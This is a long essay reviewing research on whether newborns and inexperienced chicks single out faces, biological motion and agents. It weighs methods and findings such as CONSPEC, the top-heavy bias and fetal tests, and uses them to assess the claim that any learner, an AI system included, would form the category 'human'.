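# Infant Detection of Faces, Animacy and Agents, and Whether "Human" Is a Category Any Learner Would Single Out

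## The question, the terms and how infants are tested

Human infants pay attention to other people from birth. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns, and during the first year infants also attend to how living bodies move and respond to some moving things as agents, meaning things that act towards goals. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about why. Some credit structure that evolution has built into the infant brain, while others credit learning in surroundings full of people. Few researchers now hold either view in its pure form, but they still dispute how much each source contributes.

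The dispute matters for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. One hope in that field is that any capable learner would form roughly the concept of a human being that people have, so that an AI system that had learned human concern for others would direct it at actual people. Infants seem to support this hope, since they pick out people despite knowing very little.

### From infants to machines

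Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Infants single people out very early, after little experience.
2. The best explanation is that "human" is a category that is easy to find in the world.
3. Any capable learner, an AI system included, would therefore form the category too.
4. An AI system that learns from human writing, pictures and behaviour will also pick up some of the care that humans show one another, and that care will attach to the system's category "human".
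5. The category fits real humans, so the care will track real humans.

Step 2 is a claim about why infants single people out, and the rest of the argument depends on it. If evolution has equipped babies with a face detector, their early attention shows that finding people quickly mattered to the survival of human babies, and a learner without the detector might do nothing similar. If babies instead find people by applying general learning abilities to what they see, they are a real example of what the argument requires, a learner that arrives at the category without special equipment. Even then, a baby spends much of its waking life with someone leaning over it, and a learner with other experience might settle on other categories.

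An inborn detector would not show that the category is hard to learn, either. Cain notes in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that learning takes time and can be very dangerous when survival depends on the knowledge. Evolution may therefore build in things that a child would eventually have learned from experience. In that case the infant evidence neither supports nor weakens step 3, and finding out whether other learners form the category requires studying them directly.

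### Four claims about one category

The argument also conflates four claims about the category "human". The category is learnable if the data a learner receives are enough to form it. It is prominent if the learner uses it early and often, correctly scoped if it covers humans and little else, and cared about if the learner values its members.

Each of these can hold without the next, as an example with oak trees shows. A commuter who walks past oaks every morning has all the data she needs to tell them from other trees but may never do so. The category is learnable for her but not prominent. Her son, who is collecting leaves for school, notices oaks everywhere but counts every tree with lobed leaves as an oak, including maples. The category is prominent for him but wrongly scoped. A timber surveyor identifies every oak in the wood correctly and marks them all for felling. He has the scope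 right but cares about oaks only for their price.

Infant studies bear mostly on prominence. On scope, even researchers who think babies have a great deal of inborn knowledge do not credit them with a category that matches the human species. Spelke (2022), in *What Babies Know*, argues that infants start with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which evolved over hundreds of millions of years and which humans share with other animals. As Cain describes them, one system is for understanding agents, including both people and animals, and another is for understanding beings that share experiences and form bonds. A baby could use both systems without having a category for humans alone.

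Caring about humans is yet another step. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, draws a similar distinction in his essay *Alignment By Default*, though the essay concerns human values as a whole rather than the category "human". He first asks whether a powerful learner would learn human values without labels, then whether further training on human feedback would leave a system aligned with them. He put the chance that the whole process would work at about 10%.

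### Innate, learned and present at birth

*Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) notes that artificial intelligence researchers use "inductive bias" for what statisticians call a prior, which is knowledge or structure that narrows the range of solutions a learner will consider. An innate prior is a prior that exists before the relevant experience. A tendency to look at face-like patterns would be an innate prior if infants have it before they have seen faces.

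A learned regularity, by contrast, is a pattern the learner has picked up from experience. Some face preferences look learned. Scientific American describes a 2005 study of 64 white babies in which three-month-olds looked longer at faces of their own ethnic group, while newborns showed no such preference. In a 2002 study of 102 babies, those raised mainly by women looked longer at female faces, and those raised mainly by men looked longer at male faces. A preference that follows the caregiver's sex is hard to explain by a fixed prior for one kind of face.

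Philosophers disagree about what "innate" means. Paul Griffiths argues that the word mixes three ideas: that a trait develops in the same way across many environments, that all members of the species have it, and that it is an adaptation. Traits can have one or two of these properties without the others, so he would drop the word. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, keeps it and takes it to mean "unlearned", where learning is any process that extracts information from input according to some set of rules. He treats Griffiths's three properties as evidence of innateness, especially in combination, and adds that the trait should appear early, when infants have had little or no chance to learn it.

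The universality of infants' interest in people is weaker evidence than usual that the interest is inherited. Every infant who survives has had caregivers, so we would expect the interest to be universal even if infants learned it. Early appearance is stronger evidence, but only as far as experience with people can be ruled out, and most babies see a face within moments of birth.

This is also why "innate" does not mean the same thing as "present at birth". Newborns may already have learned something in the womb, where Spelke says language learning begins. An unlearned capacity can also appear long after birth as the brain matures, much as the changes of puberty do. Carruthers warns that maturation is extremely hard to separate from learning, especially where maturation itself depends on experience. Innate traits can also change. Infants dislike bitter tastes without having learned to, but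 many grow up to enjoy coffee.

A prior can also help a learner acquire a concept without containing that concept. A porch camera might record whenever its sensor detects something warm and moving. The sensor has no representation of a person and responds to foxes as well as visitors. But most of what crosses a porch is people, so the recordings will mostly show people, and a learner who studied them could form a good concept of a person. Infants may work in a similar way, with a crude evolved bias that turns their eyes towards certain patterns and ordinary learning that forms the concept. Spelke proposes much richer core systems in *Precis of What Babies Know*, but even she places them between perception and explicit concepts and says they guide later learning.

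### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The general form of step 3 is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners, not only infants, would arrive at the same summaries of the world because those summaries are useful for prediction. The hypothesis has three parts.

The first part is that the world abstracts well. Take a gear in a machine. Write X for its complete physical state, down to the last atom, and Y for the state of some distant part of the same machine. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if

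P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)),

which means that once someone knows the summary, the remaining detail about X barely improves any prediction about Y. For the gear, f(X) is close to a single number, its angle of rotation. The jostling of individual atoms makes no difference further along, because noise in the parts between drowns it out.

The second part is that people use these summaries in ordinary thought and language, so words such as "tree" and "gear" refer to them. The third is that learners with quite different designs converge on them too. Wentworth treats the first two as empirical claims and the third as more mathematical, something that theorems might establish, though he expects it to need experiments too.

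"Human" looks like a strong candidate under the first two parts. Someone who knows that an object is a person can predict that it sleeps, talks and will probably answer a question, without knowing anything about its cells. Infants provide only indirect evidence on the third part, because they all have the same kind of brain. Their agreement with one another, or with adults, is poor evidence about other kinds of learners, unless infants find people through general learning that those learners share.

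Two learners can make identical predictions about everything they observe and still use different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee one learner's variables are a function of the other's, so that translation between them is possible. The result still holds when the conditions are met with small errors. Whether "human" meets the conditions is a separate question. The paper also cites evidence that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, though those networks learn from much the same human-made data.

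### What a look can show

Babies cannot answer questions, so most of the evidence for step 1 comes from observing their eyes. In a looking-time method, researchers infer what infants prefer, distinguish or expect from how long they look. The psychologist Robert Fantz pioneered these methods in the late 1950s. Aslin (2007) reports in *What's in a look?* that mainstream ophthalmology textbooks of the early 1960s still claimed that newborns were blind.

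The simplest design is preferential looking. An experimenter shows an infant two pictures side by side and measures how long the infant looks at each. If infants as a group reliably spend more than half their looking time on one picture, they can tell the two apart. Equal looking does not show that they cannot, because they may see the difference and like both pictures equally.

Habituation gets around that problem by making one picture boring. The experimenter shows it repeatedly, usually until the infant's average looking time over three trials in a row falls to half the average for the first three, for example from 18 seconds to 9. The experimenter then shows a new picture. If looking recovers, the infant has noticed the change and must remember something of the old picture. To test for a category, the experimenter uses many examples in the first phase, such as different animals, and then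 checks whether looking recovers more for something outside the category than for a new member of it. Aslin objects that this design can produce almost any pattern of results, depending on how much the examples differ from one another and from the item outside the category. Infants whose looking recovers for a truck after a series of cats may have grouped the cats, or may only have noticed that the truck looks very different.

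The third design, violation of expectation, compares how long infants look at possible and impossible events. In a classic experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985), young infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a block in its path. In one event the screen stopped at the block. In the other the experimenters secretly removed the block, and the screen swung all the way through the space where it had been. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, which is usually interpreted as showing that they expected the hidden block to still exist and to stop the screen.

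The design is clever because the impossible event repeated the full swing that had already bored the infants, so a simple preference for novelty would produce the opposite result. But Aslin points out that infants sometimes look longer at what is familiar, even after they have met the habituation criterion. An infant who preferred the familiar full swing could therefore look just as long as one who was surprised by it. Other experiments can separate the two explanations.

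This reflects a general problem with looking time, which interest, surprise, recognition, puzzlement and a blank stare can all raise. Aslin illustrates the problem with a political rally where the candidate's husband and a member of the rival party look at the candidate for the same length of time but for entirely different reasons. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, tested this directly with six-month-olds. After habituation, some changes openly introduced a new object, while others secretly replaced one object with another. Looking time rose in both cases and did not distinguish them. Social looking, an alternative measure, was higher after the secret replacement. So a longer look at an impossible event may be only a response to something new.

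Small samples also make infant studies less reliable. Many looking-time studies test 8 to 12 infants in each condition, and few test more than 24. In *Sample size, statistical power, and false conclusions in infant looking-time research*, Oakes (2017) took three data sets of more than 30 infants, each with a clear result, and drew 1,000 random subsamples at each of several sizes from 8 to 24. The results varied widely, with some subsamples missing the effect in the full data and others showing effects that the full data did not contain. A single small infant study, positive or negative, therefore deserves little confidence until someone replicates it.

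Infants also fuss, fall asleep and look away, and researchers must decide whose data to keep. In *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality*, the researchers dropped 57 test trials, 17% of the total, because the infant had looked for less than 2.5 seconds, too short a time to see one whole sequence. The rule is sensible, but such rules can change a result when the sample is small, and infants who sit through a whole experiment may differ from those who do not. The researchers also explained why they did not predict whether infants would prefer the novel or the familiar sequences. A study that accepts either preference has twice as many ways to succeed by chance as one that predicts a direction in advance.

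Low-level differences between stimuli matter most when testing whether infants respond to people as such. A face differs from a toy in contrast, symmetry and the arrangement of its parts, and a walking person differs from a rolling ball in the amount and rhythm of movement. An infant may respond to any of these differences and to nothing specifically human. One remedy is to simplify the display. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* uses self-propelled geometrical shapes in place of people, which removes many confounds but makes it unclear whether infants take the shapes for real agents or for something like characters in a story.

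Better measures may help, but they have limits too. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured whether the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds widened at impossible or unexpected events in four domains, including action and number, and found no clear effect common to them. They had only 21 infants, so the null result is no more reliable than a positive one would have been. Brain imaging is another option, and MIT Technology Review's *When babies see faces* describes usable scans from more than 50 infants between two and nine months old. Aslin advises looking for a consistent pattern across many experiments that vary the stimuli slightly, and preferring the simplest mechanism that accounts for it.

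## What newborns look at: faces and moving creatures

Testing babies before they have had time to learn can help separate inborn interest from learned interest. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested forty newborns whose median age was nine minutes. They slowly moved a drawing of a face, two versions with scrambled features, and a blank head shape past each baby. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow the proper face than any of the others. The delivery staff and experimenters wore partial face masks, as Morton and Johnson (1991) note in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, so the babies had probably seen little of any real face before the test.

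Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade, perhaps because it did not fit what they knew about older babies. One-month-olds looked equally long at drawn faces and scrambled ones, and a preference appeared only at about two months. Gradual learning could explain that pattern, but not a preference that is present just after birth, disappears within a month and returns a month later.

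### Following a face in the first hour

Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, first checked that the effect was real. They tested 24 newborns averaging 37 minutes old. Each baby lay on its back on an experimenter's lap. Once the baby looked at a pattern, the experimenter moved it sideways at about 5 degrees a second, and two judges later measured on video how far the baby had followed it. The experimenter did not know which pattern she was holding, because she had shuffled them and could see only their blank backs. On average the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank head shape for 21.

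Newborns followed the scrambled face nearly as far as the proper one, so most of the attraction came from the head shape having features at all. Arranging them correctly added about 8 degrees.

A second test, with 41 newborns at another hospital, examined which aspects of the face mattered. The babies saw a detailed face, three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, the same squares upside down, and a set of facial features in the wrong places. Their eyes followed the detailed face further than the upside-down squares or the misplaced features, though their head turns showed no difference. The upright squares fell in between. The difference between them and the detailed face narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), and they did not differ significantly from the upside-down squares. Morton and Johnson took the simplest view, that three dark blobs in the right places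 are enough, although this experiment alone could not establish it.

### One mechanism for looking, another for learning

Morton and Johnson attributed the puzzling results from one-month-olds to the way researchers had tested them. They compared infants of about 5, 10 and 19 weeks on two tasks. In the first, infants looked at one still picture at a time. The 5-week-olds showed no preference, the 10-week-olds looked longest at the face, and most of the 19-week-olds looked at it least. In the second, an adult held the infant in a slowly rotating chair, so the infant had to turn its eyes and head to keep the picture in view. On this task, the 5-week-olds followed the face furthest, while the older groups followed all the pictures about equally.

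A single mechanism that grew or faded should have produced the same trend in both tasks, so Morton and Johnson proposed two. The first, CONSPEC, holds rough information about the arrangement of a face, needs no exposure to faces and makes newborns turn towards anything that fits. They suggested that it sits beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that the maturing cortex suppresses it in the second or third month. The second, CONLERN, then learns what members of the species look like. They supposed that in humans it may be an ordinary learning system that learns faces well because CONSPEC keeps directing the baby's eyes to them.

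CONSPEC need not contain much information. Morton and Johnson wrote that this information "need not be species or genus specific" and only has to pick out the parent's face from the things commonly around an infant. Two circles side by side might be enough. This makes CONSPEC something like the porch camera's sensor from the previous section.

### Faces or anything top-heavy

An older explanation, the sensory hypothesis, holds that newborns look at faces because faces happen to suit their immature eyes. Its most precise version treats a picture as a sum of striped patterns, or waves, of different widths and orientations:

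I(x, y) = Σ Aₖ cos(uₖx + vₖy + φₖ)

I(x, y) is the brightness at each point, and uₖ and vₖ determine the width and direction of each set of stripes. The amplitude Aₖ gives the strength of each set, and the phase φₖ gives its position. The phases determine much of a picture's arrangement, including where the eyes are in a face. According to this "linear systems model", newborns' preferences depend only on the amplitudes, after removing detail too fine for them to see. The model predicts their liking for checks and stripes well.

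Kleiner (1987) tested the model on 48 newborns, averaging 1.7 days old, using images that combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. In the critical comparison, a drawn face appeared beside a hybrid with the same amplitudes but the phases of a lattice. The model predicts that babies will look equally at both, but they spent 69% of their time on the face. Morton and Johnson concluded that newborns respond to the arrangement of features.

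Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002), in *Newborns' Preference for Faces*, pointed out that Kleiner's stimuli confounded face-likeness with top-heaviness. The face had more elements in its upper half than its lower half, while the hybrid was almost symmetrical from top to bottom. To separate the two factors, they showed babies between one and four days old pairs of white head shapes that each contained three black squares.

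| Newborns | First pattern | Second pattern | Average looking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Lopsided, two squares above one | The same pattern upside down | 53.9 s and 37.6 s |
| 15 | Face-like, two squares above one | Lopsided, two squares above one | 41.1 s and 34.7 s (no reliable difference) |
| 15 | Face-like triangle, low in the head | Upside-down triangle, high in the head | 22.9 s and 44.2 s |

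Newborns preferred a top-heavy pattern even when neither pattern resembled a face. They showed no reliable preference for a face-like pattern when both patterns were top-heavy, and they clearly preferred the other pattern when its squares were higher up.

I put less weight on the second comparison than on the others.

It is a null result from 15 babies, and on average they looked longer at the face. Oakes's subsampling exercise showed how easily samples of this size miss real effects. In the third comparison, the face-like triangle sat in the lower half of the head, where no real face has its eyes, so a detector that was also sensitive to the features' position within the outline would not have responded to it. Ten of the 25 babies in that experiment dropped out of the final sample, mostly because they became fussy or drowsy.

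Turati and colleagues considered whether CONSPEC might have a loose template that accepts any pattern with more in the top half. They found this hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment in which newborns preferred top-heavy arrangements of five squares, some in the shape of a T, that looked nothing like faces. A general preference for top-heavy patterns accounts for both results. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004), in *Can a nonspecific bias toward top-heavy patterns explain newborns' face preference?*, extended the finding to photographs of real faces with the inner features rearranged, and concluded that faces have no special status for newborns.

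Turati and colleagues suggest that newborns may have this bias because they see better in the upper part of the visual field, perhaps because the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to direct the eyes, favours it. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, also describe a computer model that favours patterns on which the two eyes' images agree. Tested through a robot's cameras, the model reproduced the newborn preference for faces without containing any representation of a face. A face preference can therefore arise without a face template, though the model does not show that babies work this way.

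### Dark eyes on a light face

Newborns' preference for face-like patterns depends on contrast, which a simple preference for more elements at the top would not predict. Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, tested this in experiments with 105 newborns aged 13 to 168 hours. When the patterns had black squares on a white head, babies looked longer at the upright face-like pattern than at the inverted one. The preference disappeared with white squares on a black head, but returned when the experimenters put a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil.

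Results with photographs were similar. Fifteen of 16 newborns looked longer at an upright face than at one with its inner features upside down, but only 9 of 15 did so when the photographs were negatives. Another group looked longer at a woman's face lit from above than at the same face lit from below. Farroni and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Light from overhead leaves the eye sockets and mouth in shadow, so a mechanism that evolved to find faces outdoors should respond to dark patches on a lighter surface. The mechanism may also detect eye contact, since a human eye facing the viewer shows a dark pupil and iris against white.

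Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the missing preference for reversed patterns is a null result. People see dark regions more readily as objects and light ones as background, so reversing the contrast may make the pattern harder to make out. That does not explain why adding pupils restored the preference when the picture was otherwise unchanged. But a top-heavy bias that depends only on dark elements would explain both the missing preference and the effect of the pupils. It might also explain the lighting result, since light from above creates large dark areas around the eyes.

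The two accounts have become similar. Farroni and colleagues argue that whether a bias counts as a face detector depends on how well it finds faces in a newborn's natural surroundings, not on how closely it matches an ideal face. A top-heavy bias that found faces with few false alarms would do the same job as CONSPEC. In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) argue that no single low-level property explains newborns' preferences, so a sensory account would need many filters, including ones for contrast, symmetry and the shape of the head. With enough of those filters, it is hard to say what a dedicated face detector would add.

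An editorial by Dong and Zhang (2026), *Origins of neonates' face preference*, still frames the dispute as a choice between domain-specific and domain-general accounts. The choice has limited bearing on the argument about AI because, under either account, the baby starts with a bias that happens to suit faces but without a category of humans.

### Learning in the first hours and days

Both accounts assume that the bias came before experience with faces. Turati and colleagues warn that their data do not show this. The babies they tested had already spent one to four days among faces, and may have liked top-heavy patterns because they had come to like faces.

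Newborns can learn quickly. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) describes studies in which newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if they had heard her voice between birth and the test. Hearing her speak seems to have helped them learn her face.

Morton and Johnson had several reasons to doubt that learning explained the preference in the first hour. One was the masks in the 1975 experiment. They also reasoned that if babies were learning to prefer faces, the preference should grow with age. Among the 41 newborns in the second tracking test, the correlation between age in minutes and the advantage for the face was slightly negative (r = −0.20, not significant), and among 20 babies on their second day of life it was more strongly negative (r = −0.50). This evidence is useful but not decisive, because age in minutes is only a rough guide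 to how many faces a baby has seen, and older babies may have been more tired or less alert.

The most recent experiment is evidence for learning, at least by the end of the first few days. Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026), in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, showed white babies in France, aged two to five days, an adult's face and a newborn's face. A group of 21 babies preferred the adult when both faces were white and upright. The effect was large, with an average preference of almost one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.95). Neither a group of 22 who saw Chinese faces nor a group of 23 who saw the white faces upside down showed this preference.

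Adult and newborn faces both have two eyes above a mouth, so a rough face template gives no obvious reason to prefer either. If the babies preferred adult faces for some simple visual reason, such as the shape of the eyes, they should probably have preferred them among Chinese faces too. Damon and colleagues therefore attribute the preference to familiarity, since these babies had mostly seen white adults.

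That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2005 study described in the previous section, in which newborns showed no preference for faces of their own ethnic group, though familiarity with white adults might be expected to produce one. Perhaps newborns need a stronger contrast than the one between two adult faces, or perhaps one of the results will not replicate. A preference that babies learn by their third day is compatible with a cruder bias present in the first ten minutes of life. CONSPEC was meant to start the learning, and the babies in Damon's study may already have done some of it.

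### Tests before birth

Testing before birth would rule out learning from faces. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) attempted this in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, with 39 fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy. As Neuroskeptic describes in *Visual Face-preference in the Human Fetus?*, they shone three red laser dots through the mother's abdomen, either in a face-like pattern of two dots above one or with one above two. The dots appeared at the edge of the fetus's visual field, where its vision is probably better, and then moved. The fetuses turned their heads more for the face-like pattern, and Reid and colleagues concluded that the preference does not require experience after birth.

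Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues replied in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception* that the study by Reid's team had three substantial problems. In The Daily Beast's *The viral fetuses recognize faces theory is wrong*, two of these critics said the mother's tissue may have blurred the dots into a shape more like an egg-shaped blob than a triangle. A fetus that saw a blob could hardly have preferred one orientation over another. Marco Del Giudice, whose estimates of light in the womb Reid's team had used, said that both the study and the critique relied on very limited data and some guesswork.

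The paper also needed two corrections. In the first, Reid and colleagues corrected means and standard deviations affected by a tabular error, and reported that the effect kept its direction and became more significant. In the second, they disclosed that they had left out two recordings because of corrupted scans, and fixed a misprinted equation. Neither correction changed the conclusion, but the result should not carry much weight until another laboratory repeats it. In *Testing fetal abilities*, Reissland (who also worked on the original study), Wood and colleagues still describe the question of when humans become experts in face processing as unresolved.

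Even a clean replication would not settle the main dispute, because an upright triangle of dots is top-heavy as well as face-like. It also would not rule out every kind of experience as a cause. *Fetal eye movements in response to a visual stimulus* (2020) criticises researchers who treat newborn abilities as innate and so discount experience in the womb. *The Development of Attentional Biases* cites a computer model in which internally generated brain activity could influence a newborn's face bias. Such a bias would still count as an innate prior with respect to faces.

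### Moving creatures

Newborns are also drawn to some kinds of movement. Researchers study this with point-light displays, which show only a few dots at the joints of a walking body. Adults quickly see a walker, although any single frame looks like scattered dots. In 2008, Simion, Regolin and Bulf tested two-day-olds with point-light displays of a walking hen. Two-day-olds look longer at the hen than at dots that move as a rigid object, and longer at an upright hen than at an inverted one, according to *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* (2022).

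These babies had very probably never seen a hen, so they had not learned to recognise one. Their preference also cannot be specific to human movement, because the movement they preferred was a hen's. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) report in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* that newly hatched chicks are similarly unselective, and are attracted to the movement of a cat as well as that of a hen.

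Newborns also don't seem to respond to the shape of a body. When experimenters scramble the positions of the dots but keep each dot's movement, newborns look equally at the scrambled and intact walkers. The most likely explanation is that newborns are attracted to something in how individual dots move that changes when the display is upside down.

The evidence is also less consistent than for faces. In an early study by Fox and McDaniel (1982), two-month-olds showed no preference between a point-light walker and a set of moving dots, and the authors concluded that infants need some visual experience first. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, even found the opposite preference. They used a single dot whose movement either obeyed or broke the two-thirds power law, a regularity in how people draw and gesture. The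 hand slows down on tight curves, roughly according to

A = K · C^(2/3)

where A is the angular speed, C the curvature of the path and K a constant. Four-day-olds looked longer at the dot that broke the law. Méary and colleagues suggest that the unnatural movement violated an expectation, so that the result still shows newborns are attuned to biological motion.

That may be right, but it illustrates the problem with looking time that Aslin described. If a longer look at natural movement counts as attraction and a longer look at unnatural movement counts as surprise, either result fits the theory. Together, the two findings support the weaker claim that newborns can tell some biological movements from some others.

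Newborns also prefer self-propelled movement, in which an object starts to move without anything pushing it. This is a useful cue to animacy, since living things move themselves and most other things in a nursery do not. But it is very broad, and a cat or a clockwork toy would satisfy it as well as a parent. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion* (2018) notes that nobody knows how far, if at all, newborns see biological motion as socially meaningful.

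### Human faces and monkey faces

The most direct test of whether newborns look for humans is to show them another species as well. In 2012, Di Giorgio and colleagues paired human faces with monkey faces, matched for contrast and for the amount of fine and coarse detail. Newborns showed no preference, as Simion and Di Giorgio report, and a preference for human faces appeared by about three months. A later experiment gave newborns two copies of the same monkey face, one with its own eyes and one with human eyes, and again they showed no preference. In 1991, Morton and Johnson had left open whether CONSPEC could tell a human face from that of another primate, for lack of data.

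These are null results, and Simion and Di Giorgio mention a study that suggests the opposite. The experiment with swapped eyes also conflicts with evidence that newborns prefer open eyes to closed ones and a direct gaze to an averted one, although those earlier studies did not control for low-level differences between their pictures. Slater (2002), in *Visual perception in the newborn infant*, argued that newborns represent the human face in much more detail than three dots, citing their preference for attractive faces as part of the evidence. The result from Damon and colleagues suggests that babies acquire some of that detail within days.

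Still, both CONSPEC and a top-heavy bias would predict equal interest in monkeys, since a monkey's face also has two dark eyes above a mouth. This equal interest is also consistent with the hen result. In terms of the four claims, newborn studies give some support to the idea that faces and moving animals are prominent from the start, but they suggest that whatever newborns pick out is much broader than "human".

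The early preference for faces does not grow steadily into the later one. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* (2017) reviews studies with still pictures, most of which find no preference for faces between one and three months and a consistent one after about three and a half months. The later preference also has a different basis, since three-month-olds prefer a face even to a scrambled face with more features in its upper half, which a top-heavy bias cannot explain.

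### From a preference to a concept

If a baby only minutes old looks longer at one pattern than at another, it is unlikely to have learned that preference from seeing faces. Newborn experiments are therefore good evidence for an innate prior, though they do not settle its exact form.

A concept of a person requires more than responding to these cues. Adults treat a face, a walking figure and a voice as signs of the same kind of thing, and expect anything with one to have the others. None of these experiments tests whether newborns connect these signs. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023) describes faces and movement as independent properties that each attract newborns, and a baby could respond to both without linking them.

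Newborns may not connect a drawn face with a real one. Morton and Johnson cite an experiment in which newborns who had become familiar with a solid object did not treat a flat picture of it as familiar. They argued from this that seeing the mother's face could not have taught babies to prefer drawings of faces. By the same reasoning, a baby may follow a drawing without taking it for a picture of a person. Morton and Johnson claimed only that newborns follow face-like patterns further than other patterns, without any grasp of what a face means.

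How well such a bias picks out people depends on what surrounds the baby. Suppose that 90% of faces trigger it, along with 5% of other objects. If half of what comes close to a newborn's eyes is faces, then about 95% of the things that trigger the bias will be faces:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

If only one object in a hundred is a face, the same bias is right about 15% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why Farroni and colleagues judge a bias by how well it works in a baby's natural surroundings. A caregiver leans in close to a newborn many times a day, so a crude detector can work well there.

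## Animals raised without faces or visual experience

Studies of newborns can make learning an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule it out, because researchers cannot ethically hide every face from a human baby. With other animals, they can use controlled rearing, in which they raise the young without a certain kind of experience, such as seeing faces, and then test how the animals respond to what they have missed.

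Positive results are easier to interpret than negative ones. If a chick hatched in the dark approaches a face-like pattern the first time it sees anything, it cannot have learned to do so by seeing faces. But if a deprived animal ignores faces, it may have lacked an inborn interest in them or lost it through disuse. The deprivation may also have damaged its eyesight or left it too distressed to behave normally.

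### Chicks hatched in the dark

Chicks suit this method unusually well. Growing up in darkness harms developing vision in many mammals but not in chicks (Sgadò, Pross and colleagues, 2024, *Face processing in animal models*). Chicks also hatch with mature eyesight, can explore at once and badly want company, so an experimenter can put a chick between two displays and see which one it walks to. The chick's choice is easier to interpret than a baby's gaze, since a chick is unlikely to settle beside something only because it finds it puzzling.

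Vallortigara and colleagues hatched 765 chicks in total darkness and tested each one once, within a few hours of hatching. The chick entered a runway 80 centimetres long with a computer screen at each end. Each screen showed 13 moving points of light, and the researchers measured how long the chick stayed near each screen during the next six minutes.

One display was made from a video of a walking hen, with points on its main joints. The chicks preferred it to the same points rotating together like a solid object, and to points moving at random. They did not prefer it to a scrambled hen, in which each point moved as before but from a different starting position, or to a walking cat, a potential predator. Each comparison used 95 or 100 chicks, several times the number of babies in a typical infant study, so these two null results are more trustworthy than most null results from newborns.

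Vallortigara and colleagues think that semi-rigid movement attracts the chicks. In a walking vertebrate, some points stay a fixed distance apart while other distances change. A person's elbow and wrist, for instance, are always equally far apart, but the distance from wrist to knee changes as the person walks. However, the chicks still liked the scrambled hen, even though moving the points of a swinging limb to new positions generally means they no longer stay a fixed distance apart. The chicks may have been responding only to how individual points move, which is also the most likely explanation for human newborns.

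Chicks also notice how objects start moving and change speed. Vallortigara's *Born Knowing* describes an experiment in which one object bumped into another and set it moving, and chicks preferred the object that had moved by itself. They also prefer an object that suddenly speeds up over one that moves at a constant speed. This preference disappears if a screen hides the moment the speed changes, even though the chicks still see the object move at one speed before the screen and another after it.

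*Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* reports that chicks did not prefer an object that faced the way it was going. Researchers had expected them to, because animals usually move this way. Females unexpectedly favoured the alternative.

### Hens, polecats and schematic faces

Lorenzi and Vallortigara, in *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy*, describe a 1988 experiment by Johnson and Horn in which chicks with no visual experience preferred a stuffed hen to the same model cut into pieces and scrambled on a box. But the chicks did not prefer the hen to a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a relative of the weasel. The arrangement of head and neck, which all three animals share, attracts them. Chicks also approach simple drawings of faces and photographs of human faces.

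These experiments are relevant to whether newborns prefer faces or only top-heavy patterns. Sgadò and colleagues report that inexperienced chicks approached a schematic face over several equally top-heavy patterns that were not face-like. Turati and colleagues found no reliable preference in a similar comparison with 15 human newborns. Perhaps chicks have a more specific bias than babies do, or the human study was too small to detect a real preference. The chick result shows at least that evolution can produce a bias more specific than a preference for top-heavy patterns.

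Sgadò and colleagues describe recordings from a region of the chick brain that may correspond to the human prefrontal cortex. In young chicks that had never seen a face, some neurons there responded more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an upside-down or lopsided one, or to parts of a face. These neurons may contribute to chicks' preference for face-like patterns.

The chicks' preferences for faces and moving creatures are innate priors in the sense used here, because they exist before the chicks have seen either, but they still depend on some experience. Vallortigara and colleagues put each chick on a treadmill in the dark for half an hour before the test, because earlier work had shown that physical activity is crucial for the preferences to emerge.

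### Imprinting and Lorenz's boots

A chick's first preferences matter because they influence what it learns next. In filial imprinting, a young bird quickly learns to recognise one object, normally its mother, and follows it. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* (Lemche, 2020) describes this learning as building on innate preferences, and adds that the bird afterwards recognises its siblings as well as its mother. Imprinting happens most readily during a short sensitive period. In chicks, a thyroid hormone determines when that period begins, and experiments suggest that the enzyme that produces the hormone can make imprinting possible again later.

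In the most famous demonstration, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz hatched goslings in an incubator and found that they became attached to the first moving thing they saw within about 36 hours of hatching. Some became attached to Lorenz or, according to *Attraction to Motion* (2005), to his boots, and followed him as they would have followed a goose.

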